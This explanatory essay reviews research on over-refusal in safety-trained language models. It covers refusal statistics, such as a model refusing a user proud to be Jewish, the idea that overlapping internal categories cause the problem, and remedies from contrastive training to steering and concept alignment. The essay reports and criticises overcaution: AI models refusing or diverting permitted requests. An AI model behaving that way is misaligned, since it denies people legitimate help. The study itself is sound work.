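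This is roughly how Anthropic handled biology when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier at first sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic said it expected many false positives but feared that someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. Legitimate research can look much like weapons research. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the category and reported about 85% fewer diversions, though questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

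Other errors are harder to justify as caution. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, citing discrimination. These models seem to have learned a category of hate that includes some mentions of the people it targets. Airavata produced unsafe answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any of the models. A category can therefore be too wide for one group and too narrow for another, and making a model refuse more or less for every group won't fix both.

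*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's internal grouping causes over-refusal. The researchers removed the harmful part of each harmful request in a safety training set. For example, "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became a request to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 71.4% after it, even though harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training. When the researchers rephrased the requests to be much less like the originals, the rate fell to 45.4%. The ordinary questions that a Llama 2 model refused were also closer to the cleaned requests, by cosine similarity of activations, than the questions it answered.

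Lu and colleagues explain the spread in terms of training. When a developer trains a model to refuse prompt $x$, the probability that it refuses another prompt $x'$ changes roughly as

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where $K$ measures how far a change to the model's weights made for $x$ also moves its outputs for $x'$. If $K$ between a murder request and the Python question is three times as large as between the murder request and a question about hurricanes, training on murder will raise refusals of the Python question about three times as much. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, $K$ between harmful and alarming-but-harmless prompts was high from the start.

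### Training on examples from the boundary

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless requests that lie close to harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples based on their cleaned requests. Lu and colleagues added a contrastive training stage before safety training. It moves the activations of harmful prompts closer together in a middle layer and pushes those of harmless prompts that sound alarming away from them, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate.

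Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, combined contrastive training with a change to the weight updates. They found that updates from harmful examples lie mostly along a few directions. They subtracted the parts along the ten strongest of these directions from the updates for harmless boundary examples, so that learning to answer harmless requests would interfere less with learning to refuse harmful ones.

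| Study and model | Compared with | OR-Bench-Hard requests not answered | Failures on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary safety training | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Xue and colleagues, uncensored Llama 3 | Safety training with general harmless examples | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | Ordinary training on the same examples | 41% → 27% | 3% → 3% |

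All three methods reduced over-refusal, though the rows aren't directly comparable because the comparisons and the tests of harmful requests differ. Xue and colleagues' model still refused far more harmless requests than the 16.8% it had refused before safety training. Chen and colleagues also trained on some prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, so their results on two benchmarks held out of training are better evidence. On one of these, OKTest, the original Llama 2 13B answered 72% of harmless requests. Ordinary training on the 500 examples raised this to 94%, and the full method to 97%. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 64%, 75% and 87%. Ordinary training on good examples therefore produced most of the full method's improvement in Llama 2 13B, but less than half of it in Gemma 7B.

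Lu and colleagues got much less from adding boundary examples to ordinary safety training. In Llama 3 8B, this left the share of OR-Bench requests answered at 59%, while contrastive training raised it to 85%. Boundary examples may have helped less here than in Chen and colleagues' work because they made up a smaller share of the training data, at most 250 of about 21,000 examples compared with 100 of 500.

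Chen and colleagues only partly reproduced the advantage of the contrastive stage. On OKTest, it scored higher than ordinary training in Gemma (80% vs. 75%) but lower in Llama 2 13B (91% vs. 94%). However, they applied it to chat models that had already had safety training, while Lu and colleagues designed it to come before such training. These studies also used fairly small, older models, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to current ones.

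Reinforcement learning can also be used to train on harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for each answer to a harmless prompt, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. The judge's instructions describe five degrees of refusal, from a direct answer to a reply that lectures the user and rejects even safe related requests. This scale can catch partial refusals that a yes-or-no count would miss. But because the reward for not refusing applies to the model's answers, it may teach the model to answer the Python question without weakening the model's association between that question and violence.

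Steering is the quickest fix because it requires no retraining, but it can make the answers worse. Removing a direction for mistaken refusals from Qwen2.5 7B led it to answer as many harmless OR-Bench requests as Lu and colleagues' training did. However, a judge model preferred the steered model's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the contrastive version.

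### What it costs to narrow a category

Xue and colleagues' results show that an overly narrow category lets harmful requests through, and current models face the same risk. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's set when tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds). It avoided assisting harm in 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.34% for Opus 5 and 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap with Opus 5. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely.

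That may not be a simple failure. Many such answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict. Some public health workers would probably call such an answer good harm reduction. It is also unclear from the figures whether fewer refusals caused the lower score, because other aspects of training changed too. With Anthropic's own system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on harmful requests and refused only 0.34% of harmless ones.

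If a developer changes only how cautious a model is, reducing harmful assistance increases refusals of permitted requests, and vice versa. Separating harmful requests from permitted ones more accurately can reduce both errors. This seems to have happened with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), it refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security work, compared with 88.7%. An audit should therefore report both rates before and after a repair.

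Correcting a mismatch can also damage unrelated abilities. After Lu and colleagues' contrastive training, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

### Explaining the principles

Boundary examples show a model where a category ends but not why. A reason could settle cases that nobody thought to include. For example, if violence is wrong because it hurts someone, then stopping a program or beating an egg isn't violence. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its principles instead of only listing them. Anthropic says that post-training aims to align its models' behaviour with the values in that constitution.

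There is less evidence for this remedy than for boundary examples. Anthropic's published results describe finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the rest of post-training. In a more specific case, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. This shows that changing a written definition can move a category's boundary in practice. But the classifier is separate from Fable 5, and its new training data also covered more of the boundary, so the explanations may not have caused the change.

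A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same boundary examples, give only one copy the reasons, and compare the two on kinds of request that the examples don't cover. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a coherent list of values was associated with greater robustness. Choosing such a list may help a model keep to its values, but it doesn't correct mistakes about where each value applies.

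### Training on what people find similar

A more ambitious remedy is to change the model's whole grouping to match people's. Researchers can show people three items, ask which is the odd one out, and train the model until it represents that item farthest from the other two. For harms, the items might be killing a process, restarting a computer and killing a person.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) analyses this problem for systems that infer what people want from what they do. For example, if someone returns a lost wallet because they consider keeping it theft, a system that doesn't count keeping lost property as theft might infer that the person has no use for money. The paper shows that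 ignoring differences in concepts can produce systematic errors about values, and proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) tested simple learning algorithms, embedding models and language models. Those with more human-like representations learned human values with less feedback and took fewer harmful actions while learning. This is a correlation across models, so it may partly reflect that better models both have more human-like representations and learn values more easily.

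Training on human similarity has gone furthest with images. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues compared vision models with people on distinctions ranging from fine to broad in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). A harm taxonomy needs a similar range, since a model has to distinguish fraud from theft and both from violence. But people agree much more about whether a dog resembles a wolf than about whether blackmail resembles persuasion.

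How similar two harms seem also depends on what else they are compared with. Fraud and theft seem more alike next to arson than next to embezzlement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) found, again with images, that taking context into account brings models' similarity judgments closer to people's. A single table of distances between harms would omit this effect of context.

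### Whose taxonomy should the model match?

One objection to the whole procedure is that people disagree about harm, so any target favours some people's views. The first step of the audit makes the choice of target visible but doesn't justify it.

Many mismatches don't raise this problem, however. Hardly anyone thinks that stopping a program is violent or that being proud of one's heritage is hateful. A developer can compare the model with several groups of people and start with the cases where it disagrees with all of them. Over-refusal may include many such cases. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the choice of judge hardly affected the over-refusal rates but greatly changed the rates of harmful compliance. The judges were models, though, and people might disagree more.

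Matching the average is a poor goal for contested cases because an average can hide disagreement. It would be better for the model to reflect the disagreement, or for the developer to choose and publish a rule. People affected by a harm should also have more say than an average gives them. In DisaBench, for example, disabled contributors could veto categories. Someone still has to decide which groups to consult, and that decision is political as well as technical.

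A refusal policy also doesn't have to copy anyone's taxonomy. Anthropic's experts could agree completely on which biology questions are harmless and still disagree about how many of them to block for safety. They would be disagreeing about the costs in the formula above, and more data on how people group biology questions wouldn't resolve that.

### Has the grouping changed, or only the answers?

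Another objection is that training may teach a model to give the right answers without changing its underlying grouping. Lu and colleagues found evidence of this in ordinary safety training, where refusals rose sharply but the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming barely changed. A model trained this way to answer the Python question might refuse again if a user writes "slaughter" instead of "kill", or if the developer adds more safety training.

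Their contrastive training reduced the similarity substantially, but they measured this on 25 prompts of each kind and drew the harmless ones from the XSTest prompts they had used for training. The model could have learned to separate just those prompts. The improvement on other benchmarks suggests that it learned something more general, but measuring the similarity on new prompts would test this more directly.

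A model may sometimes distinguish harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones and then lose the distinction before it answers, in which case its grouping isn't what needs repair. Chen and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 2 7B and found that the two kinds of prompt were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. This is weak evidence, because points that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be separate in the full space. Lu and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on the internal features of recent models don't reliably separate the two kinds of prompt.

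The last step of the audit should therefore also test behaviour other than refusal. If a developer has trained a model to answer the Python question, they could ask the model to sort it and other requests into categories, rate its potential for harm, or decide whether a workplace filter should flag it. If only the refusals have changed, the repair may be good enough for a chatbot that answers programming questions, but using the same model to moderate posts would be riskier, since it might still flag the question as violent.
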